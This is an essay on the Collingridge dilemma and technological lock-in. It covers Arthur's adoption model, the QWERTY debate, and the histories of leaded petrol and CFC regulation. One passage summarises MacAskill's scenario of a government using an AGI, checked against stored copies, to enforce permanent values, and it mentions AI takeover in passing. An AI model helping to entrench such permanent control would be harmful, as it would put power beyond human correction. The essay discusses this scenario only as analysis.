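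The strict reading implies that trying to control technology is futile. *Social Control of Technological Risks* rejects this reading on historical evidence, since industrial democracies have reduced many environmental burdens and limited many new risks. Liebert and Schmidt note that such pessimism could also support technological determinism, because a technology that nobody can shape in effect follows its own course. Collingridge himself made a weaker claim, calling control difficult and "not rarely impossible", which leaves room for success. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies the dilemma to AI in critical infrastructure, stresses that he did not think the dilemma insurmountable.

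The moderate reading is much easier to defend, but it gives less guidance. A regulator who accepts it still has to find out which date comes first for a particular feature of a particular technology. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) criticizes the dilemma for identifying a timing problem without explaining what keeps people ignorant. That is a fair criticism of the one-sentence version most people quote, but it is less fair to Collingridge's book, which offers the hedging circle and the dogmatism of experts as explanations.

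### Who does the controlling?

Another criticism is that Collingridge separated society too sharply from technology, picturing society as acting on it from outside. Genus and Stirling name Johnston (1984) among the critics who held this view. Collingridge replied in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Genus and Stirling find this reply somewhat defensive, though they agree that he was well aware of institutions.

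Collingridge's list of obstacles supports his reply, since competition and dogmatism are facts about institutions, but his model of control supports Johnston. In *Critical Decision Making* (1982), he imagined a single controller who receives signals about a system and adjusts its settings, like someone steering a vehicle. Liebert and Schmidt compare this outlook to an engineer's description of a machine tool, and note that Collingridge sometimes switches to the passive voice, which leaves the controller unnamed. Hughes's histories seldom have a single controller, and several of the groups whose help Merz needed were part of the system he wanted to change.

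Kiran makes a related objection to the sharp division between early and late. He argues in *Responsible design* (2011) that technology and society define each other, so society never meets a finished technology at some later stage. He applies this to a Dutch telecare project in *Does responsible innovation presuppose design instrumentalism?* (2012). He wanted the designers to leave room for patients and health workers to shape how they used the equipment, instead of trying to settle every ethical question through technical requirements. Much of the steering would then happen in the middle of development, while people are still working out what the technology is for.

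This softens the dilemma for features that users can alter, such as how a nurse and a patient divide the work of monitoring an illness, but it helps less with features that no individual user can change. A household in north-east England, for example, could not change the frequency of its electricity, however early it was consulted.

Liebert and Schmidt separate three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, about knowledge and about who has the power to act, and they doubt all three. Their main reason is that researchers now pursue practical purposes even in work that would once have counted as basic research, a mode of science they call "technoscience". If the purposes are visible at the start, people can debate them without having to predict consequences. This helps when the harm follows from the purpose, as it does with a weapon, but it is little use against side effects. Nobody who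 built cars in 1908 intended to pollute the air, so a debate about their intentions would not have revealed the problem.

### The pacing problem

Many writers treat the dilemma as another name for the pacing problem, the idea that technology changes faster than law can follow. Larry Downes stated this idea as a law in 2009, writing that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, calls the dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem", though he thinks it puts more emphasis on social causes and implies a solution, controlling technologies pre-emptively while they are young.

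The two problems are different, however. A parliament that could pass any law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still have Collingridge's, because at first it would not know which law to pass. A slow parliament facing a pollutant whose effects everyone understands has a pacing problem even though it has the knowledge it needs. Recent writing on AI is still divided on this distinction. *The Moral Check* (2026) treats the lag in regulation as an instance of the dilemma, while *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats the pacing problem as a separate difficulty that makes the dilemma worse. The second treatment is better, since faster legislation would solve the pacing problem but not the dilemma.

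Thierer's charge about pre-emptive control is stronger, at least as a description of how people use the dilemma. He cites the bioethicist Wendell Wallach, who argued for managing harmful technologies "upstream", before they become entrenched. Thierer connects such proposals to the precautionary principle, which he defines as holding back an innovation until its developers can prove that it will do no harm. The dilemma's premises do not support pre-emptive control, because if people cannot know the harms early, they cannot know what to pre-empt, and a ban is also a decision made in ignorance. Collingridge preferred decisions that people could easily reverse. Even so, Liebert and Schmidt suspect that applying his criteria strictly might mean developing no new technologies at all, which is close to what Thierer fears.

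Thierer answers that societies adapt and "muddle through". That is an odd phrase to use against Collingridge, who took much of his approach from Charles Lindblom, the political scientist who wrote *The Science of Muddling Through* in 1959. Thierer and Collingridge both expect people to proceed by trial and error, but they differ over who may stop a trial. Collingridge wanted disparate interest groups to share power, each with a veto. Thierer is a leading advocate of "permissionless innovation", which lets innovators go ahead without asking first. In *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, Dotson (2015) counts that attitude among the barriers to democratic control of technology.

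*Glass Half Empty*, an essay on Google's camera-equipped glasses, argues that privacy law should lag behind technology because people instinctively resist new devices and then adapt to them. The feared harm does sometimes disappear as people adapt, but adaptation is also what Collingridge meant by entrenchment. People may stop objecting to a device because they have learned that it is harmless, or because they have arranged their lives in a way that makes objecting difficult, and the lack of objections alone does not show which has happened.

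### What most citations leave out

Genus and Stirling studied how writers on responsible innovation, a movement to bring public concerns into research and development, use Collingridge's work. They found that many cite the dilemma but few engage with the rest of his work. Those who cite it usually give the two halves of the problem and perhaps add that decisions should be easy to correct. They tend to leave out competition, dogmatism and scale, as well as the philosophy behind the book.

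That philosophy came from Karl Popper, who held that scientists make progress by exposing errors in their theories. Collingridge thought decisions about technology should work the same way. He opposed what he called the justificationist view, that a decision is rational only if it can be fully justified in advance, and he distrusted methods that turn ignorance into probabilities. Given these views, the dilemma looks like an argument against relying on prediction, and it gives little support to people who respond to it by calling for better forecasts. Popper's influence also explains why Collingridge wanted scrutiny to continue after a technology had become entrenched. By that stage, most people who cite him have moved on to the next emerging technology.

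Genus and Stirling think that some problems remain even when Collingridge's book is read in full. Collingridge did not explain how to identify in advance the people whom a technology will affect, or how they would gain influence over richer and better-organised opponents. His preference for small steps is also hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change, where societies may need to replace large systems quickly. Genus and Stirling point out that small steps can add up to a large change, but they concede that the tension remains.

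## Momentum, lock-in, dependence and irreversibility told apart

How quickly a society can replace a large technical system depends on what holds the system in place. Scholars often use several terms for this interchangeably. Sovacool and colleagues, for example, list momentum, "path dependence" and "lock-in" as terms for the same tendency of such a system to continue on its course. Distinguishing the terms is useful because they refer to different causes, and a remedy for one can fail against another.

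### Four kinds of persistence

Momentum, in Hughes's sense, comes from people inside a growing system who want to keep using what they have built up. It weakens when growth stops benefiting them or when someone gives them a different goal. Leuna's synthetic petrol around 1930 had momentum but little lock-in, dependence or irreversibility. IG Farben's managers kept pushing it, but drivers could use petrol from crude oil just as well.

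Lock-in is a state, created by users, in which each new adopter gains by joining the leading option, even if another would have served everyone better. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of a fifteenth-century clock in Florence cathedral whose hand turns anticlockwise, a convention that died out after about 1550. No industry had to promote clockwise clocks. A clockmaker today could build an anticlockwise one for the same price, but the buyer's guests would misread it. Lock-in ends if enough users switch together, or if someone makes the options compatible, as electrical transformers did for Britain's many voltages.

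People depend on a technology if they would suffer a serious loss without it and have no adequate substitute. Their dependence grows as they stop maintaining alternatives, and a reserve or a second source reduces it. A person with type 1 diabetes depends completely on insulin, but can switch to another manufacturer's product and doesn't benefit from using the same brand as other patients.

A change is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state, however much they spend. Thalidomide's German manufacturer withdrew it in 1961, and doctors could prescribe other sedatives, so the drug was easy to give up. But the children it had injured in the womb kept their injuries for life. Such harm can only be prevented. Many changes that people call irreversible are just expensive to reverse. For example, Britain could have converted its electricity supply back to a patchwork of frequencies if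 anyone had been willing to pay for it.

Path dependence is a broader idea than any of these. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, defines it as the dependence of economic outcomes on earlier outcomes as well as present conditions. The railway engineer George Stephenson had worked on coal tramways near Newcastle with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and he kept that gauge for his later railways. More than half the world's railways now use it, although most engineers have favoured a broader gauge. Path dependence can be harmless. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, give the example of a man who parts his hair on the left all his life because he happened to start that way.

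### Switching costs, vested interests and lost skills

Spain's railways have a broader gauge than those of France, so trains cannot simply run across the border. This incompatibility has become more costly as Spain has traded more with the rest of Europe, but Puffert reports that the estimated $5 billion cost of conversion has ruled out a change. That $5 billion is a switching cost, which would have to be paid even if every Spaniard wanted the standard gauge.

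Vested interests are a separate obstacle because they can block a change that would more than pay for itself. Until the mid-twentieth century, British railways carried coal in small, antiquated wagons, many of them owned by collieries. According to research by Scott that Puffert describes, modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent. But the law required the railways to carry the old wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. This compensation was an expense for a railway, but only a transfer between groups for the country as a whole. The old wagons disappeared soon after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, so vested rights were not the only obstacle.

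People may also be unable to change because nobody remembers how to do anything else. In the 2000s, American officials refurbishing nuclear warheads found that they could no longer make a material known as Fogbank, because they had kept few records of the process and most of the staff who knew it had retired or left. Money was available and no rival interest opposed the work, but engineers still needed years to recover the method. Lost skills prevent even a willing organisation from going back, unlike the acquired skills behind Hughes's momentum, which make staff reluctant to change. Compensating opponents does not solve this problem, so somebody has to keep practising the older method or at least write it down properly.

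### Arthur's model of lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled how lock-in can arise from a series of sensible individual choices, first in a 1983 working paper and then in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each adopter chooses once, knows what each technology is worth at that moment, and gains more from a technology the more people have already chosen it. Nobody owns either technology or sets its price.

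Suppose each adopter values the preferred technology at 10 and the other at 6, plus 1 for every earlier adopter of the technology chosen. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B, someone who prefers B compares 10 + *b* with 6 + *a*. She chooses A once it leads by at least 5, since at a lead of 4 the two are worth the same to her and she follows her own taste. People who prefer A choose it anyway, so from then on everyone picks A and the lead can only grow. In *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) restate the general condition that the lead must exceed the gap in preference divided by the benefit each earlier adopter adds.

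Before that point, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. The average number of adopters needed to reach a given lead, in either direction, is the square of that lead, so a lead of 5 takes 25 adopters on average. If each earlier adopter adds a benefit of 2 instead of 1, a lead of 3 is enough. That takes 9 adopters on average, which makes the open period almost two-thirds shorter.

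Even someone who knew everyone's preferences could work out only the odds of each technology winning. In the first example, A's chance of winning is (5 + A's lead) ÷ 10. It starts at 50 per cent, then rises to 60 per cent if the first adopter happens to choose A or falls to 40 per cent if she chooses B. After lock-in, one person's choice no longer changes the odds.

Suppose a government then decides that B would be better. When A leads by 5, an adopter who prefers B would still gain 1 more from A, so a subsidy of just over 1 would get her to choose B. The subsidy has to exceed the lead minus 4, which is 16 for a lead of 20 and 96 for a lead of 100. An adopter who prefers A needs 8 more than that. If each earlier adopter adds 2 instead of 1, the subsidy rises twice as fast with the lead.

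The total cost grows even faster. If the government pays every new adopter enough to choose B, whatever their taste, until A's lead falls to 4 and choices become mixed again, it spends about 69 starting from a lead of 10 and about 264 starting from a lead of 20. Even then, A would have a 90 per cent chance of winning once the payments stopped. Arthur concluded that small subsidies do nothing after lock-in, while large ones may swing the whole market and drive out the leader.

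These results depend on the benefit of a technology continuing to grow as more people adopt it. If that growth stopped after the first three adopters in the example, no lead could make up for a preference gap of 4, and both technologies would survive. Arthur accepted that technologies can share a market when their returns level off. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff add that a force besides the market and the technology itself, such as a political decision, can break an existing lock-in.

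The lock-in in this example is not harmful either, because A and B have equal merit. Arthur used different payoffs to show how harm could arise. In that case, all adopters agree that A is worth 10 to its first adopter and B only 4, but B improves three times as fast and would overtake A after 30 adoptions. Each newcomer sensibly takes A, so B never gets started. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that somebody who could foresee B's future would have a reason to buy the rights to it, sell it cheaply to early adopters and recover the loss later. This is a good answer for a patented product but a much weaker one for something like a railway gauge, which nobody owned and whose future importance the first builders did not foresee.

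### The argument over QWERTY

The best-known supposed case of harmful lock-in is the standard typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to the printer Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys by trial and error so that the metal typebars would jam less often. Remington took over manufacture in 1873, but sales were poor, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Typewriters with no typebars to jam soon appeared. Some had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that were enough to spell over 70 per cent of English words.

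In David's account, touch typing made QWERTY the standard. Teachers adapted the method to Remington's QWERTY keyboard from its start in the late 1880s. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could hire people trained on them, which gave more people a reason to train on QWERTY. By the 1890s manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. David attributed the outcome to three conditions: keyboards and skills had to match, each typist's choice made the same choice more attractive to the next, and nobody could recover the time spent on training. He concluded that competition had standardised the industry too early "on the wrong system".

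The evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system came largely from tests of a rival layout that August Dvorak patented in 1932. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. They judged the favourable experiments unreliable and pointed to ergonomic studies that gave Dvorak an advantage of only 2 to 6 per cent. Even *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page that sets out the layout's merits, concedes that the Navy study was biased at best. The story of QWERTY's inferiority had spread widely by 1996, when Reason's *Typing Errors* reported that the Apple engineer Steve Wozniak had repeated it in *Newsweek* and a writer in the *Harvard Law Review* had built an argument on it.

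More generally, Liebowitz and Margolis separate harmless path dependence from two kinds of regrettable outcome. In the first, people made the best choice they could and later learned that another would have been better. In the second, they knew of a better choice and could have made it, but did not. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only the second kind shows that a market has failed, and they doubt that it is common. Their own example is the contest between video recorders, in which an early lead did not keep a product ahead when it suited buyers less well. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS machines overtook it within months of their launch in 1977 because they recorded for longer.

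Puffert thinks the two sides are partly answering different questions. David mainly wanted to show that history matters, while his critics wanted to know whether a market had failed to make an improvement that was worth its cost. The critics seem right that retraining the world's typists would cost more than it gained. Their argument that QWERTY won on merit is weaker, because they never dealt with David's claim about who taught typing. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists for new offices, but offered no evidence that manufacturers did so.

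Records from the 1890s could help settle how QWERTY won. If manufacturers commonly supplied training with their machines, the shortage of typists for other keyboards would matter much less. Between 1895 and 1905, some makers offered the same machine with either the Ideal or the QWERTY keyboard. Their order books, if any survive, could show where buyers chose QWERTY. David's account implies that they did so mainly in towns where schools taught it. If buyers also chose it where offices had to train beginners, that would suggest they thought it was better.

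An experiment could test whether QWERTY does harm now. Researchers with no stake in the result could randomly assign beginners to QWERTY or Dvorak and give them equal practice. They would also need to compare typists retrained on Dvorak with typists given the same extra hours on QWERTY, because practice alone improves speed. Past testers were not always impartial. A message-board thread, *Dvorak keyboard*, quotes a 1949 letter in which Earl Strong declared his opposition to retraining, before he ran a government test that favoured QWERTY. The thread is weak evidence, but the possibility of bias on both sides is a reason to want a better trial. Even a perfect trial would not show how common harmful lock-in is. That would require studying a large set of standards chosen without regard to how they turned out, and David himself warned that his single story could not settle the matter.

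Collingridge's dilemma does not depend on which side of this argument is right. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that reasonable choices can turn out badly and be costly to reverse. They decline to call such choices inefficient, since nobody knew better at the time, but a government still has to decide what to do about the resulting harm.

### Values and power that might last indefinitely

The philosopher William MacAskill applied a similar idea to institutions and moral values in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He described a recurring pattern of early plasticity and later rigidity, in which people can reshape an institution easily at first but only with difficulty later. Americans amended the United States Constitution, for example, eleven times in its first six years and only sixteen times since.

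Hughes would have recognised this, but Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, goes much further. He looks for events that could easily have gone another way, would have effects lasting a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and would predictably make the long-run future better or worse. MacAskill argues that such lasting effects are possible even if nothing in history has lasted that long, because empires fall and beliefs change. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot.

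MacAskill expects history to settle because new technology could remove the usual causes of change. Rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and rivals or unexpected inventions upset their plans. He imagines a dominant government that trains an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, to enforce a constitution. The government stores copies of the system in several places so that it can reload the original to check later versions if they drift from their purpose. Much longer lives, or the power to design the preferences of future people and digital minds, could preserve a set of values too. If one power also dominated the world, or if defence became much easier than attack, outsiders could no longer force a change.

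A regime would not need all this from the beginning. Leaders who are secure for 10 years could use the time to make themselves secure for another 20, and then for 40, a process that MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". A regime with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage would have about a 35 per cent chance of completing ten stages, which add up to more than 10,000 years. But if the risk stayed at 10 per cent per stage, the regime would almost certainly fall eventually. To last indefinitely, it would have to keep reducing the risk quickly from one stage to the next.

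Hughes's momentum offers no prospect of lasting indefinitely, because it resides in staff who retire and equipment that wears out. MacAskill is concerned with who holds power and what they value, and he argues that the outside shocks that redirected Hughes's systems might become rare. He also uses "lock-in" differently from Arthur. Arthur's adopters would gain by switching together but not by switching alone, whereas MacAskill's rulers could change society at any time but never want to. Compatible equipment or a subsidy might help Arthur's adopters switch, but the only protection against MacAskill's lock-in would be to prevent anyone from gaining such control.

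The historical evidence for this larger claim is thin because it concerns something that has never happened. MacAskill gives examples of rulers trying to entrench themselves, from the crusade against the Cathars to Stalin's purges, but all those regimes eventually fell or changed. The rest of his case depends on what future technology will allow. One reader of his summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, objected that self-modification and newly designed beings would lead to instability. Both permanence and instability seem possible, since beings able to fix their values could also change them. MacAskill does not treat permanence as certain. He estimates that this century will remove about a third of the expected variation in how good the long-run future could be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction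 or a takeover by AI.

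## How entrenched technologies have been changed

The lasting regimes MacAskill describes have no precedent, but societies have changed several technologies after millions of people had come to depend on them. Two of the best-documented cases are lead in petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Both show that late control can work, but that a lot of harm can build up first.

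### What happens to large systems after they mature

The phases that Sovacool and colleagues add to Hughes's list (reconfiguration, contestation, and stagnation or decline) differ mainly in who controls the system.

During reconfiguration, the existing managers adapt the system and stay in charge, so it can change a great deal without outsiders gaining any influence over it. Electricity companies reconfigured their systems when they linked regional or national grids and adopted common standards. Larger networks gave British utilities more freedom to choose their customers. The utilities pursued big commercial users and eased out poorer households through high deposits, prepayment meters and disconnections.

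Contestation begins when somebody challenges the managers' control, either gradually or in a crisis. On 17 October 2000, a few years after the government privatised Britain's railways, a broken rail derailed a train at Hatfield, north of London. The industry imposed emergency speed limits at 81 sites that day. By the end of November, inspectors had found cracked rails at 3,400 sites, 850 of which had speed limits. The accident led to a financial and institutional restructuring of the whole railway that changed its ownership and oversight, but trains kept using the same routes and much the same equipment.

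The American electric streetcar declined after it had become entrenched. It arrived in 1888, and by the First World War nearly every town of more than 10,000 people had streetcars. They provided all public transport in American cities in 1914. By 1937 only 4 per cent of cities with public transport relied on streetcars alone, while half relied on buses alone. Buses were faster and could let passengers off at the kerb, and the number of cars rose from 8.1 million in 1920 to 23.1 million in 1929. The streetcar companies had tracks, power supplies and enough legal influence to drive most unlicensed taxis out of business, but these advantages did not prevent the decline.

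The decline of streetcars shows that heavy investment does not guarantee a system's permanence. It is poor evidence that governments can correct a harmful technology, because a competitor took the streetcars' passengers and nobody had to identify a harm. Drivers and oil refiners in Los Angeles later defended the system that replaced streetcars. Sovacool and colleagues conclude that fully established systems rarely disappear. More often, a challenge pushes them back into reconfiguration, so late control usually means changing part of a system that keeps running.

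### Which risks have societies handled well?

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, compares what people knew about various risks with their power to act on them. He finds that industrial democracies have managed familiar dangers such as air pollution well, along with some they understood poorly.

Nuclear power stations and airliners are too complex for engineers to work out every way an accident could happen. Engineers can still build in several layers of protection, and operators can make caution part of their training and routines. These technologies are easier to control because a fairly small number of competent organisations run them, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle.

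Parson also includes risks from research itself. In the early 1970s, biologists worried that their first experiments combining DNA from different organisms might release something dangerous. Decades later, a few physicists feared that new particle colliders could set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Nobody could estimate these risks with any authority, but public agencies funded most of the work, and the researchers formed a small community that could agree to wait. The biologists paused their experiments, assessed the danger and resumed under tighter laboratory rules.

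Societies have struggled more when the way a technology causes harm is newly discovered, as when a chemist traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust in the 1950s. Scientists at first disagree in good faith about such a discovery, and firms with something to lose raise objections too. Societies also struggle with harms that depend on how people respond. For example, more efficient cars make each mile cheaper, so people drive more, which cancels up to a third of the fuel saving. Regulators then have to influence millions of drivers as well as a few manufacturers.

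Parson's remaining group consists of loosely defined technologies, such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and AI. Each term covers many activities with different risks, so a rule based on the term can restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. Researchers easily worked around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

Parson's most contentious success is nuclear power, Collingridge's leading example. Parson cites projections of no radiation deaths from the Three Mile Island accident, almost none from Fukushima in 2011, and about 4,000 from Chernobyl in 1986, plus about 35 people who died soon after the explosion. Pollution from American coal power stations caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010. Parson suggests that the United States could replace those stations with Soviet reactors, suffer three Chernobyls a year and still save thousands of lives. On his own figures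 the saving would be about 1,100 lives a year, and there would be none if each accident killed 10,000 people, an earlier United Nations estimate that he mentions in a footnote. He also counts about 50 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima, but Japanese authorities have attributed more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the hardships of displacement.

Nuclear power still looks much safer than coal after these corrections. But a low death toll does not refute Collingridge's objection, because a safe reactor can still be an expensive mistake. Parson accepts that a few decades may be too short to judge very rare disasters, and that nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons are less strictly controlled. The record supports the narrower claim that engineers can limit a danger they cannot fully analyse if they build in precautions from the start.

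Luck may explain some of the other successes. Letting pollution grow and cleaning it up later works only if the environment does not suddenly collapse in the meantime. The collider and DNA experiments caused no catastrophe, but Parson admits that this does not show whether the assessments were sound or humanity was lucky.

### Leaded petrol

Scientists warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale. In December 1921 researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol prevented engine knock, a combustion fault that limited engine power. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) describes how scientists at Harvard, Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then wrote to the company about the danger. The US Public Health Service asked whether the additive might be a serious menace to public health. Thomas Midgley, who led the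 research, replied that the company had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

Midgley knew of substitutes for lead. Petrol containing 10 to 20 per cent ethyl alcohol resisted knock as well as leaded petrol did, and other companies sold petrol blended with benzene. But a penny's worth of lead treated a gallon, and in 1923 he estimated that the additive could earn about $36 million a year.

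In October 1924 lead poisoning killed five workers within a week at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey, after some had become delusional and violent. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. At a government conference in May 1925, officials from the companies behind the lead additive claimed it had no practical substitute, and one compared it to "a gift from heaven". A committee of medical experts then had only a few months to study garage and filling station workers. In January 1926 it found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that wider use might prove more hazardous and asked for the research to continue.

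Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, correctly predicted in April 1925 that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens", according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. For the next four decades, most research on the subject came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on industry money. Kehoe taught that some lead in the body was natural and that small amounts did no harm. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Earlier researchers had mistaken widespread contamination for the natural level.

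No federal agency had clear authority to act until 1970, when Congress passed the Clean Air Act and the government set up the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) recall that they were young officials when they drafted the first lead limits, and that many colleagues expected them to fail. A lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid job. Industry representatives told the agency that lead was an essential mineral and warned that as many as 50 refineries might close. The federal health department also opposed the rule, partly because its officials thought lead paint was the real problem.

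In November 1973, the EPA (1973) ordered refineries to cut the average lead content of their petrol to 1.7 grams per gallon by July 1975 and 0.6 grams by July 1978. Lead manufacturers persuaded a court to set the rule aside in January 1975, but the full appeals court restored it in March 1976. Bridbord and Hanson know of only one refinery closure that anyone blamed on the rule, and that refinery was small and old.

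A change in car design also helped the agency. Carmakers had chosen catalytic converters to meet limits on other exhaust gases, and lead disables a converter, so a separate rule required filling stations to offer unleaded petrol for new cars. General Motors had helped to create the market for leaded petrol, but it had sold its share in the additive business in 1962 and now needed unleaded petrol.

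In March 1985 the EPA cut the limit on lead in gasoline from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.10, effective 1 January 1986 (EPA, 1985). Its experts expected this to protect 172,000 children from harm in 1986 alone (Wilson, *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action*, 1985). A complete ban on leaded fuel for American road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996. Elsewhere, 117 countries still used leaded fuel in 2002, and Algeria became the last to stop in July 2021 (UNEP, *Era of leaded petrol over*, 2021).

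Leaded petrol did widespread harm in the meantime. Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, report that in the late 1970s nearly 80 per cent of young American children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. American health officials now recommend action at 3.5. The share of children above 10 had fallen by 98 per cent by around 2000, mainly because of the switch to unleaded petrol. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate that leaded petrol lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, or between two and three points each on average. Lead from old exhaust fumes also remains in the soil, and wind still lifts it into the air. It accounts for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the lead in London's airborne particles.

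This history fits Collingridge's dilemma less well than it first appears to. Experts recognised the danger while the product was new and substitutes were available, and control eventually cost far less than the industry had predicted. The delay had more to do with what Collingridge called dogmatism. For almost fifty years, no public body had both the authority and the independent evidence to overrule the companies that profited from lead.

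### CFCs and the ozone layer

At first, people really did not know that CFCs were harmful. Midgley's team developed them as refrigerants in 1928, and they replaced toxic or flammable gases. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. CFCs seemed unusually safe because they hardly react with anything near the ground.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart. This releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. A year later, as *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* recounts, the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan warned that CFCs were also powerful greenhouse gases.

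Consumers began to boycott spray cans, which could easily use other propellants or a simple pump. According to Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning*, the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had agreed to ban CFC aerosols by 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to change because their makers had no equally good substitute ready. An industry lobby and the Reagan government then slowed further controls in the United States.

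Changing forecasts helped the opponents. Molina and Rowland had predicted that the world would lose 7 to 13 per cent of its ozone over a century. By 1984, as Reason's *The Hole Story* points out, the US National Academy of Sciences thought the total might rise by 1 per cent. The following year, British scientists reported that about half the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, a loss none of the forecasts had predicted.

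Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty at first required only a partial cut in CFC production. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted controls for years but came to support international limits as it developed substitutes it could sell. In March 1989, ministers meeting in Brussels accepted the need for a complete phase-out. Rich countries ended almost all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, so governments later restricted those too.

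CHE (2013), an environmental health network, cites a United Nations estimate that controls on CFCs prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. The estimate depends on a model of what would have happened without the treaty. CFCs break down slowly, so the damage already done will last for decades. Scientists do not expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover fully until the 2060s.

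Joe Farman, who led the team that found the ozone hole, credited the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement" in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*. One piece of luck was that manufacturers had based their refrigerants on chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, so if they had used it instead, the damage could have become severe before anyone knew to look for it.

### When does late control work?

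In both cases scientists could measure the harm, manufacturers had a substitute, a few companies made the product, and governments had or created the authority to restrict it. Having a substitute was clearly not enough, since petrol companies had one in 1921. Measuring the harm was also not enough while the people measuring it depended on the industry.

Having few producers can help or hinder regulation. A regulator can inspect a handful of chemical companies more easily than millions of drivers. But those companies can organise and pay for resistance, while the families they harm are scattered and may not know the cause. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes many other cases with the same imbalance, in which the costs of prevention are usually immediate and fall on someone identifiable, while the harm from inaction comes later and is spread widely.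 Having few producers became an advantage with lead and CFCs once regulators had legal power and some of the large companies could profit from the change.

These conditions come from two successes, so they need testing on a case that has gone less well, such as lead in batteries. According to Chen and colleagues, the world now produces about 16 million tons of lead a year, whereas leaded petrol released about 9 million tons in its whole history. About 85 per cent of the lead produced goes into batteries. Doctors can detect the harm with the same blood test as before, but between 10,000 and 30,000 informal workshops recycle batteries in low- and middle-income countries, exposing an estimated 6 to 17 million people to lead. Even in China, where the law is on the inspectors' side, they cannot reach every workshop, and recyclers handle 30 to 40 per cent of lead batteries illegally.

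The conditions are easier to tell apart in the case of paint. Manufacturers have made good lead-free paint for decades, but about half of the world's countries still have no legal ban on lead in paint.

The case of turmeric in Bangladesh suggests that having few producers makes change easier but is not essential. Some suppliers coloured the spice with a lead compound, which raised its lead content to as much as 500 times the national limit. Many small traders sold the contaminated turmeric, but a nationwide campaign of food testing and public education removed it from the market. Officials could test the spice where people bought it, and traders lost little by selling it without the lead. These cases are too few to rank the conditions with confidence, but they suggest that authority matters most when inspectors can use it where the harm arises.

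### Slow reversals and fast technologies

The regulation of leaded petrol and CFCs is evidence against the strict reading of the dilemma, that informed control never comes, but in both cases it was slow. The first US federal limits on leaded petrol came 51 years after the first warnings, and a complete ban took another 23. The CFC treaty came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and rich countries took nine more years to stop production.

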